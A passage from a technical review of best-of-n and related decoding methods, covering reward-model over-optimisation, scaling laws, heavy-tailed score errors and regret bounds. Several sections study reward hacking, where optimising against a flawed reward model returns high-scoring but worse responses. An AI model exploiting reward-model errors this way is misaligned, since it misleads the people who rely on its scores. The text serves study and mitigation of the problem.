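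An older bound from Aminian and colleagues, log[N/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−βR))], uses only the range R of the scores, so it can't distinguish a reward model that gives high scores to common responses from one that gives them to rare responses. Phan and colleagues tested this on a set of eight possible responses, keeping N, β and the range fixed while moving the high scores from common responses to rare ones. The true divergence rose substantially and the average of D followed it closely, but the older bound did not change.

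### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues point out that two settings can be hard to choose in practice, and they propose Best-of-Poisson, a decoder with one setting, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always a candidate to return, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. It uses μ + 1 candidates on average.

Randomising N brings the output close to a tilted policy. If x is the percentile of the returned response, its density is

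(1 + μx) · e^(−μ(1 − x)).

Tilting by the percentile gives a density proportional to e^(βx). The Best-of-Poisson density is also exponential in x, apart from the slowly changing factor 1 + μx. When the scores are uniformly distributed and the two policies have the same average score, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds the tilted policy's by at most about 0.007 nats. For large μ, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is close to log(μ + 1) − 1. With an average of 16 candidates, it is 1.78 nats, slightly below the 1.84 nats of best-of-16.

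That gap is tiny, but the gap for ordinary best-of-n is also small. With uniform scores, the same kind of calculation puts its divergence at most about 0.023 nats above the matching tilted policy's at any N. The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is finer control at low strength, because μ can take any positive value, while best-of-n has no setting between one candidate and two.

Khalaf and colleagues justify assuming uniform scores on the grounds that any set of scores becomes uniform when each is replaced with its percentile. Best-of-n then closely matches a policy that tilts by percentile, but a policy that tilts by the raw score can be quite different. In the table above, where the raw scores are normal, best-of-64 uses 0.4 nats more than the tilted policy with the same average score. Percentiles discard the difference between a response that is barely the best and one that is far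 ahead. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether large score gaps reflect real differences in quality.

A random N also makes the computation per answer unpredictable. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) rules out best-of-n with a changing N for real-time robot control, where response times must be stable. Soft best-of-n avoids the problem because β can change while N stays fixed.

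### QAlign

These decoders all choose from independent draws, so they are limited to what the reference model happens to produce. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) introduced QAlign, which instead improves one response step by step. QAlign is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution by making random changes and accepting or rejecting each one.

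The chain starts with an ordinary response. At each step QAlign picks a random position in the current text, keeps everything before it and has the reference model write a new ending. It accepts the new version with probability

min{1, exp(β · (r̂(new) − r̂(old))) · length(old)/length(new)}.

A new version of the same length always replaces the old one if it scores higher. If it scores one point lower, it has a 14% chance of replacing the old one at β = 2. The rule includes a length ratio because a random cut is less likely to land on any particular position in a longer text. The reference model's probabilities cancel out of the rule because that model generates the new endings, which therefore already appear in the right proportions. This means QAlign works with any model that can continue a given text, including a closed model behind an API.

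The chain samples from the tilted policy π_β if it runs for long enough. More computation brings it closer to this fixed target, whereas in best-of-n more computation also makes the decoder stronger. Faria and Smith set β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals on 128 samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This rule adapts β to the scale of the scores and keeps the chain moving, but it does not use true reward, so there is no reason to expect it to find the β with the highest achieved reward.

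QAlign averaged 67.1% accuracy and best-of-n averaged 53.5% across five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. Both methods used the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 1,024 samples per question.

Much of this difference may come from voting. QAlign chose the most common answer in its chain or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others, while best-of-n returned its top-scoring response. A majority vote over ordinary samples, with no reward model, reached 62.3%. QAlign's 4.8-point advantage over that vote is better evidence for the method than its 13.6-point advantage over best-of-n.

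A vote that weights independent samples by exp(β · r̂) targets the same tilted policy as QAlign, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of QAlign's chain. The weighted vote averaged 59.2% across all five benchmarks, but a very poor result on the instruction-following benchmark accounts for much of its shortfall against QAlign. On the other four, it averaged 61.6%, compared with 65.0% for QAlign and 59.7% for the plain vote. With a reward model trained for mathematics, best-of-n led QAlign on GSM8K until its error rate began to rise with more samples.

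Each step rewrites half the text on average, so a chain of n steps generates about half as many tokens as n independent samples. But the steps must run one after another, while independent samples can run in parallel. Given enough hardware, a thousand samples can take about as long as one.

QAlign's strength is also harder to measure, because no candidate count bounds it. One estimate uses the slope from the previous section, where the KL divergence of the tilted policy rises with β at the rate β · Var_β(r̂). Running chains at several values of β gives the variance of the scores at each, and integrating β · Var_β(r̂) over β then gives the divergence. The estimate's accuracy is limited by how well the chains converge.

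### The reference model's own temperature

Language models have their own temperature setting, T, separate from the 1/β that controls the reward. It raises the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) to the power 1/T, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The model's output is more predictable when T is below 1 and more varied when T is above 1.

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, derive a rule that contains both settings. They maximise the chance that at least one of k samples passes a check, such as a program's unit tests. One constraint keeps the samples diverse, and another keeps them plausible to the original model. For whole responses, with p as the model's probability at T = 1 and U as the result of the check, the solution is

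q(y) ∝ (p(y) · e^(η·U(y)))^(1/T) = p(y)^(1/T) · e^((η/T)·U(y)).

In this rule, T also divides the reward term, so the decoding strength is β = η/T. In soft best-of-n, by contrast, T changes the candidates, and β acts separately on their scores.

In the earlier political example, tilting at β = 1 raised the probability of the neutral answer from 10% to 23%. If each answer is a single token and T rises from 1 to 2, that probability becomes 48% with β held at 1, or 35% with η held at 1, since the strength then falls to 0.5. Without any reward, the higher temperature would still raise it from 10% to 25%. The KL formula for best-of-n leaves out this shift because it measures only the distance from the model at the temperature that generated the candidates.

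For longer texts, applying temperature token by token is not the same as applying it to whole responses. Suppose a model starts with word A 60% of the time and then picks evenly among 100 continuations, and starts with word B 40% of the time and always continues the same way. At T = 0.5, token-by-token sampling squares 0.6 and 0.4, so A's share is 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives B a 98% share, because each response that starts with A has a probability of only 0.006. Papagiannis and colleagues show that the two methods agree when the possible continuations carry similar weight after every candidate token. To correct for the difference, their exact token-level rule replaces U with a value for each partial text, computed backwards from the end.

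Practitioners often raise the temperature when they draw more samples. In a temperature sweep on coding problems, the best temperature rose with the number of samples, k. Papagiannis and colleagues prove the same trend, but only under their rule for how much diversity to require at each k. If the diversity requirement is fixed, the best policy is the same for every k. The trend makes sense for best-of-n, because choosing among near-identical candidates gains little, though a very high temperature produces too much implausible text.

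They also tested a practical decoder that estimates the value of partial programs at uncertain points. Across three models, two coding benchmarks and three values of k, it had the highest pass rate in 16 of 18 comparisons. On the MBPP benchmark with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and k = 5, it reached 54.5%, compared with 36.7% for a tuned fixed temperature. Many of the other gains were smaller than the variation between runs, and each run used only 64 test problems.

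### Costs and choice

| Decoder | Cost per answer | Settings | Does doubling every score change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | N responses and N scores, in parallel | N | No |
| Soft best-of-n | N responses and N scores, in parallel | N and β | Yes, unless β is halved |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ + 1 responses and scores on average, in parallel | μ | No |
| QAlign | About half a response and one score per step, in sequence | β and number of steps | Yes, unless β is halved |

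All four also depend on the generation temperature, which should stay fixed while the other settings are tuned.

Best-of-n is a good default when the size of score differences means little or the scale varies from prompt to prompt. It also takes the least compute of any method for weak decoding, because lowering the strength means drawing fewer candidates. But N sets both compute and strength, so using more compute always means optimizing harder against the reward model.

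Soft best-of-n adds a second setting, β, which is worth having when score gaps are informative. It gives two candidates with nearly tied scores nearly equal chances of being chosen, whereas best-of-n always takes the higher. It also lets an engineer draw a large pool and still decode moderately, at a fixed response time. However, it generates more candidates than best-of-n would need for the same divergence. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing β from examples with known true rewards, and Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-n.

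Best-of-Poisson is suitable when selection should depend only on how the answers rank and the desired strength falls between whole values of N, provided that the compute used per answer can vary. QAlign makes most sense when response time matters little and the task needs many samples from one tilted policy, for instance to take a vote. It can also build on a good opening that independent draws would rarely complete well, so it can reach higher scores than a pool of the same size, including high scores the reward model has given by mistake.

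## Testing the reward model among its highest-scoring responses

During over-optimisation, the scores keep rising while the achieved reward falls, so a tester can't detect it from the scores alone. The tester also needs true rewards for responses like those the decoder returns, which come from the top of the score ranking. As the two-model example showed, a reward model can be nearly perfect on ordinary responses and still fail on the highest-scoring ones.

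### The first measured curves

Measuring true reward with human labels at many levels of optimisation is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as optimisation increased.

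The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, and the reference model's average gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial, so the formulas describe the data without explaining it. But the researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they increased N to 60,000.

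The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best N is 54, at about 3 nats, doubling N would reduce the gain by only about 1%, and the gain would not disappear until 12 nats, or about 440,000 candidates. On the reinforcement-learning curve, the gain disappears at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves bent later. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same training data four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

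Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. KL divergence is therefore a good scale for comparing settings of one method, but a safe limit found for best-of-n doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward.

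Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data size, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 test prompts. As the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain rose roughly in line with √(log M).

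They start from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If the comparisons give no information about other responses, the best possible policy picks the best of those 2M. With normally distributed rewards, that gains at most about √(2 · log(2M)) standard deviations. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by less than 40%. Under the same assumptions, a KL divergence much beyond log M nats can't increase the reward further.

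The argument is only a sketch, because a real reward model does generalise to responses it has never seen. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fits the data only slightly better than log M, explaining 99.2% of the variation rather than 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so more comparisons always meant more varied prompts.

All these experiments use the gold model in place of people, so they don't measure any difference between its scores and what people want.

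They also don't explain why the curve turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues also show that independent normal noise added to a normally distributed true reward, as in the earlier raw-score example, can't cause the downturn.

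### Achieved reward by score percentile

For best-of-n, one curve contains everything needed to predict a downturn. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of the reference model's responses at score percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. As in the KL calculation for best-of-n, the winner's percentile has density N · u^(N−1). The other candidates are independent of the winner's quality once its percentile is fixed, so a winner at percentile u has an expected true reward of Q(u). Averaging over u gives the achieved reward:

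V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u from 0 to 1.

Khalaf and colleagues use this formula to tune decoders, and Gui and colleagues build a test of the reward model on it.

Here is a small invented case. A language model writes programs, and the true reward is 1 if a program works and 0 if it doesn't. By score, 30% of programs in the bottom half work, 60% of those between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 80% of those between the 90th and 99th. In the top 1%, where the reward model has fallen for some superficial feature, only 20% work. The integral becomes

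V(N) = 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.99^N − 0.2 · 0.9^N − 0.3 · 0.5^N.

| Candidates N | 1 | 4 | 13 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of returned programs that work | 46% | 63% | 68% | 52% | 25% |

The best N is 13, and from N = 82 the decoder does worse than picking a program at random.

An ordinary ranking test would barely reveal the defect. This reward model ranks a working program above a broken one 67.5% of the time. If 80% of the programs it scores in the top 1% worked, that figure would rise only to 68.7%, but the success rate at N = 256 would rise from 25% to 80%.

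### How often the curve can turn

The effect of one more candidate explains when a downturn is possible. It changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner. For any percentile u, the chance that the current winner lies below u and the new candidate above it is u^N · (1 − u). Adding up the changes in Q that the new winner jumps across gives

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u).

Because the weights are never negative, adding a candidate to best-of-n can lower the expected reward only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of adding the hundredth candidate depends mainly on whether Q rises or falls around the 99th percentile. In the programming example, Q steps up by 0.3 and 0.2 and then down by 0.6, and at N = 13 the step down begins to outweigh the two steps up.

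Khalaf and colleagues tried to show that the curve can't turn more than once. Their theorem concerns decoders with one strength setting, where a stronger setting always shifts relative probability towards higher percentiles. Best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and tilting by percentile all meet this condition, along with a second one on how the density changes with strength. For any bounded true reward, the theorem holds that the achieved reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. The slopes of Q at its two ends then determine which of four cases applies:

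| Q at the lowest percentiles | Q at the highest percentiles | Achieved reward as strength grows | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement |
| Rising | Falling | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Falling | Rising | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
| Falling | Falling | Falls throughout | Immediate decline |

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose responses are worth 1 between the 50th and 95th percentiles and again in the top 0.05%, and worth 0 everywhere else. The formula for V(N) gives 0.45 at N = 1, 0.75 at N = 4, 0.05 at N = 90, and 0.99 at N = 10,000, so the curve rises, falls, and rises again. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with decoding strength.

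Gui and colleagues prove that V can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V also has at most one peak, and a tester can stop at the first N where another candidate brings no gain. If Q has several turning points, that stopping rule can miss a better, larger N. This can happen when a test averages Q over easy prompts, where it peaks at a low percentile, and hard prompts, where it peaks near the top.

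The table needs another correction, because the slope of Q at the lowest percentiles governs values of N close to zero, and no decoder can draw fewer than one candidate. If Q rises briefly and then falls, a decoder can therefore get worse from the second candidate on. The slope at the highest percentiles is more useful because it determines the direction of the curve at large N.

### What a very high score implies about quality

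The top of Q depends on what we can infer about a response from an extreme score. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The score is the true reward plus an error, so a score of 5 could come from a good response with an error of 4 or a bad response with an error of 5. The table below gives the odds that the response is good at three scores. The figures are new calculations, and the last column follows the results of Gui and colleagues.

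| Error | Odds at score 2 | Odds at score 5 | Odds at score 20 | Best-of-n as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 90 | 290 million | Approaches the best reward |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Reaches a plateau |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | Returns to the average |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 for bad responses and 1 for good ones | 2.0 | 0.015 | Almost 0 | Approaches the worst reward |

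With Gaussian errors, an error of 20 is so much rarer than an error of 19 that a score of 20 is overwhelming evidence that the response is good. Best-of-n keeps improving as n grows, but very slowly. When true rewards span a continuous range, the remaining gap typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n).

A Laplace distribution falls off by the same factor for each extra unit of error. Beyond a certain point, a higher score is therefore no further evidence that a response is good, and the share of good responses levels off at 2.7/3.7, or 73%. Drawing more candidates after that neither helps nor hurts.

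Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors have heavier tails, so very large errors are relatively common, and an error of 20 is hardly less likely than one of 19. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of quality, and as n grows, the average quality of best-of-n responses returns to that of the reference model. Mixing even a small share of heavy-tailed errors into Gaussian ones eventually has the same effect, because the heavy-tailed errors produce the most extreme scores. For Student-t errors and equal numbers of good and bad responses, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and about 23 with five.

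In these first three cases the error is independent of the true reward. More generally, if independent errors have a log-concave density (one whose logarithm never curves upwards, as with Gaussian and Laplace errors), the expected true reward from best-of-n can't fall as n grows, whatever the distribution of true rewards. If the density isn't log-concave, some mix of good and bad responses makes Q fall somewhere.

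The last row of the table drops the independence assumption. Bad responses now have more variable scores than good ones, so they account for almost all the extreme scores, as they did under Model A. A difference in spread changes the log-odds in proportion to the square of the score, while a difference in quality changes them only in proportion to the score, so at high enough scores the effect of spread always outweighs the effect of quality.

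Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already shown how heavy tails undermine the usual protection, a limit on KL divergence. If a response from the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, a policy that gives 1% of its probability to responses scoring above 1,000 raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. Giving one part in 100,000 to responses scoring above a million raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore reach any average score while staying as close to the reference model as one likes, and its true reward may be no better than the reference model's.

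Best-of-n can't use this loophole, because it multiplies the probability of any response by at most N. A second result from Kwa and colleagues is closer to best-of-n. They select responses at random from those scoring above a threshold and let the threshold rise. If errors are independent with heavy enough tails, the average true reward returns to that of the reference model, as in the third row of the table. If the tails are lighter than any exponential, as with Gaussian errors, the true reward grows without limit, because their theorem doesn't assume a bound on it. Gui and colleagues do assume a bound, so in their version the true reward approaches its maximum.

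Kwa and colleagues then checked the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores from the Starling 7B reward model looked approximately normal. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

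Independent errors with light tails don't cause over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on the true reward, though they acknowledge that the earlier reward models may have had heavier tails. Over-optimisation can occur even when errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, errors are Gaussian but occur only on responses of middling quality. Nearly all the extreme scores then come from those responses, so selecting harder stops improving the true reward.

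### Failures in simulation and on real tasks

Gui and colleagues first simulated 162 combinations of true-reward distribution, error type and correlation between score and true reward, drawing 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates for each. The 54 combinations with uniformly distributed true rewards match the theory most closely. As the number of candidates N increased, the true reward of the highest-scoring candidate rose and then fell in 24 of these combinations, kept rising in 20, and levelled off or gave no clear result in 10. The 24 were exactly those with Student-t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the theory also predicts a return to the average, but so slowly that the true reward was still rising at N = 512.

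A higher correlation delayed the downturn but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true reward.

They ran 12 more combinations with Gaussian errors whose spread depended on the true reward. In the six where good responses had larger errors, true reward was still rising at N = 512. In the six where bad responses had larger errors, four curves turned down, as described earlier. The worst fell 1.94 from its peak, more than the highest possible true reward of 1.73, so it ended below random choice. Another, whose reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, peaked at N = 32 and then fell 0.60. At higher correlations than this, the curves had not turned down by N = 512, although the theory predicts that they eventually will.

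In a test on real answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the curves had a statistically clear downturn. When they received only the answer, only the Tulu 3 reward model's curve did. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at N = 256 (95% interval: 3 to 9 points). The share of correct answers among that model's top-scoring 1% was 3 points lower than among all answers.

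The downturn probably came partly from a change of format. In the failing condition, the reward model didn't see the question, and the answer also moved into the place where the user's message normally goes. Gui and colleagues tested the effect of the missing question by keeping the normal conversation format and replacing the question with a fixed placeholder. The clear downturn disappeared, and the top 1% was again 5 points better than average. Supplying the wrong question didn't produce a clear downturn either. A test of a reward model should therefore use exactly the format that the decoder will use.

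The widest test used public data from Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark for reward models. It contains 32 responses per prompt from four language models, on five tasks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, programming and instruction following. With 13 reward models, there were 65 combinations of task and reward model. The top-scoring responses were worse than average in only six of them, all in programming.

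One of the six reward models, Eurus-7B, peaked at N = 2 and had lost 6 points by N = 32. Three others gave worse results than a random pick from N = 2 on. At N = 32, Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B had each lost about 17 points compared with a random pick, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model had lost 8. Starling-7B's scores on other text looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues, which seemed safe, but the shape of the score distribution doesn't show whether the high scores belong to good responses.

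The broken programs near the top of the ranking were about 13% longer than other broken programs, and more likely to parse, define the requested function and include documentation. The problem also depended on which model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the top-scoring programs by Llama 3 8B were 13 points better than average, while those by Claude 3 Haiku were 13 points worse. A reward model that passes the test with one reference model may therefore fail it with another.

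These results suggest that clear failures are rare at N = 32, at least for models from 2024, but they give little evidence that failures stay rare at much larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that no set of K candidates can rule out a later decline, because a small enough change at the very top of Q barely affects the curve up to K but can still make it fall after that.

### Tail excess and a cap on N

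Gui and colleagues summarise the top of Q with the tail excess, which is the average true reward of responses scoring above a chosen percentile minus the average for all responses. A negative value means that the highest-scoring responses are worse, on average, than a random pick. With 32 candidates per prompt, they compare the top four with all 32.

Their procedure turns this into a limit on N:

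1. Draw K responses to each test prompt from the reference model, and obtain a score and a true reward for each.
2. Rank each prompt's responses by score. Where scores tie, give each tied response the group's average true reward. Then average the true reward at each rank over all prompts.
3. Split the prompts into two halves, and calculate the tail excess on the first half.
4. If it is negative, estimate V(N) for every candidate count under consideration and cap N at the best one. Otherwise keep N = K.
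5. Measure the gain from the cap on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

The estimate in step 4 doesn't require running the decoder. If r_j is the average true reward at rank j, counted from the lowest score, then

V(N) ≈ Σ r_j · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that rank j is the highest among N responses drawn from the K. Take K = 4, with average true rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 from lowest to highest score. The top response is 0.05 worse than the overall average of 0.45, so the procedure looks for a cap. The estimates for N = 1 to 4 are 0.45, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.40, and the cap is 2.

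Splitting the prompts matters because the best of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The second half gives an unbiased measure of what the cap achieves.

On the public data, the cap raised accuracy by 9 percentage points over best-of-32 in the six combinations with a negative tail excess. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was under 1 point because most had no negative tail excess to correct. A form of soft best-of-n that weights candidates by percentile, with its strength tuned on the same first half, performed almost identically. The cap is preferable because it is simple and saves computation by drawing fewer candidates.

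The fraction of top-scoring responses to average should depend on the number of candidates, N. The top eighth of the ranking mostly determines the result at around N = 8, and the top 1% at around N = 100. In the invented programming example, the top eighth has a tail excess of +0.25, so the procedure would set no cap at N = 32, even though the decoder has already lost 5 points from its peak there. The top 1% has a tail excess of −0.26. Anyone planning to use 100 candidates should therefore test at least the top 1%, which takes pools of well over 100 responses per prompt.

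Most of the work is in obtaining the true rewards, which takes little effort for programs with unit tests and mathematics problems with known answers, but a lot for open-ended advice. Estimating the tail excess requires labels only for the top responses and a random sample from the whole pool, which can reduce the work considerably. Choosing the cap also requires labels for responses further down the ranking.

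### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Few teams label large pools of their own responses. Most choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, where it picks the better response from a small set. This works fairly well for best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark is a strong signal of best-of-n performance. *RM-Bench* (2024) finds that reward models with higher benchmark scores brought larger best-of-n improvements to a 13-billion-parameter language model in programming and mathematics.

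Accuracy is a weaker guide for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, found that among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. RewardBench 2 treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for training, and recommends reusing the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model rather than the model itself. This is partly because training, unlike best-of-n, depends on how far apart the scores are, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* showed.

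Ranking accuracy was also a good predictor in the tests by Gui and colleagues, who used measurements on one half of the prompts to predict where a cap would help on the other half. Tail excess ranked a case where the cap helped above one where it didn't 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for plain ranking accuracy, a difference well within the margin of error. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, was right only 35.5% of the time, worse than guessing. They had no suitable data for a comparison with Best-of-Tails, a decoder that adapts to the shape of the score tail.

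Accuracy worked so well as a test because the six failing reward models were bad at ranking in general. They ranked a correct program above an incorrect one only 39% to 54% of the time, so an accuracy test on programs from the same language models would have identified all of them. But this accuracy was measured on the same task and responses the decoder would use. A reward model's score on a public leaderboard is an average over many tasks and over responses from other language models, so it could easily hide a weakness in programming.

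Good accuracy also isn't enough to choose N. On mathematics problems with the question removed, the Tulu 3 reward model ranked 58% of pairs correctly on MATH and 57% on GSM8K, but its best-of-n accuracy clearly fell only on MATH. The simulated reward model with 82.8% accuracy would look good on most leaderboards, but it was a good choice only up to N = 32.

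## How much sharpness a given reward error allows

A team without true labels for the highest-ranked responses may know only the reward model's average error on ordinary responses. Several papers prove what a decoder can guarantee from that average alone. They agree that best-of-n needs a limit on N, but differ on whether a well-chosen N is enough or a more cautious decoder can do better. The answer depends on how error and success are measured.

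### Reward error and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a single prompt and assume that scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and some maximum, taken as 1 from here on. They measure the reward model by its mean squared error on the reference model's responses:

ε² = E_ref[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²].

An ε² of 0.0001 could mean that every score is off by 0.01, or that one response in 10,000 is off by 1 and the rest are exact. A guarantee based on ε² has to cover both cases. The guarantee also requires scores and true rewards to have the same zero point and unit, which Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't ensure.

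A decoder's regret is the gap in achieved reward between some comparison policy, π*, and the decoder. How hard π* is to match depends on coverage, which Huang and colleagues express as

C = E_π*[π*(y)/π_ref(y)].

If π* is the reference model itself, C is 1. If π* returns only responses from one group, in the reference model's own proportions, C is 1/p, where p is the group's probability under the reference model. In the earlier political example, always giving the neutral answer has a C of 10, because the reference model gives that answer 10% of the time. A large C therefore means poor coverage. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) notes that sampling helps only if the reference model gives good responses a non-negligible probability.

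The same coefficient limits how badly a score can mislead a decoder. If C_π is the coefficient of the decoder's own output distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|expected score − achieved reward| ≤ √(C_π · ε²).

Sharper decoding raises C_π and so loosens this limit. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the tilted policy has C_π = e^(β²). The inequality holds even though such scores don't stay between 0 and 1. The factor that multiplies ε is 1.6 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 2 and 90 at β = 3. With ε = 0.01, the inequality guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if β is below about 2.1. Cutting ε to 0.001 would raise that threshold only to 3.0. These figures, like the other worked examples below, are new calculations.

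### A limit for every decoder

Some regret is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that for any decoder, and any coefficient C of at least 16 that the reference model allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with error ε² and a comparison policy with a coefficient of at most C for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²).

A simple case shows why. Suppose the responses fall into ten equally likely groups and all get the same score. The score is exact for nine groups, but every response in the tenth is really worth √10 · ε more. The mean squared error is then ε², and a policy that returned only the undervalued group would have a C of 10. Because the scores are identical, they can't be used to identify that group, however many candidates the decoder draws. Any decoder gives at least one group a probability of 10% or less, and if that group is the undervalued one, the regret is at least 0.9 ·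 √10 · ε, or 0.028 with ε = 0.01.

### Best-of-n under squared error

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that

regret ≲ C · log(1/ε²)/N + √(N · ε²),

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The result holds once N is larger than roughly C · log(1/ε²).

The term √(N · ε²) bounds the reward lost by relying on inaccurate scores, and it grows with the number of candidates, N. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any response by at most N, so its own coefficient is at most N, and the term follows directly from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound.

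The term C · log(1/ε²)/N accounts for the loss from drawing too few candidates. Rejection sampling can approximate π* by drawing responses from the reference model and accepting each with a probability proportional to π*(y)/π_ref(y). If the sampler caps that ratio at M, it loses at most C/M of π*'s probability and needs about M · log(1/ε²) draws to accept a response with high probability. With N draws, M can therefore be about N/log(1/ε²), and substituting this into C/M gives the term. Best-of-n scores at least as high as this rejection sampler because it returns the highest-scoring response in the same pool.

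The next table takes C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001 and sets the missing constants to one.

| Candidates N | C · log(1/ε²)/N | √(N · ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 700 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Only the shape of this curve is meaningful, because the real constants could move the best N a long way from 700. Regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two of the three sums guarantee nothing. The bound also covers the worst case, and N can be far larger if the reward model's errors happen to fall on low-scoring responses.

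The shape does show how a better reward model affects the best N. If the squared error falls a hundredfold, the N that minimises the sum rises about sixfold, to 4,200, and the sum falls from 0.40 to 0.10. The limit for every decoder, √(C · ε²), falls tenfold. Best-of-n therefore gains less from a better reward model than the limit allows. At the best N, its bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, while the limit shrinks in proportion to ε.

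Huang and colleagues show that a tighter proof could not remove this shortfall. For every N, there is a case with a small C in which best-of-n has a regret of order ε^(2/3) or more. The case may depend on N, so the result doesn't describe a single task on which every N fails. But it does mean that knowing C and ε is not enough to choose an N that always reaches the limit.

Best-of-n does much better under a stricter form of coverage. Let C_max be the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses, where C is only the average under π*. The bound then becomes

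regret ≲ e^(−N/C_max) + √(N · ε²).

With C_max = 10 and the same ε², this is 0.08 at N = 46, compared with the earlier minimum of 0.40. The exponential term shrinks so quickly as N grows that N can stay small, and best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of √(C_max · ε²).

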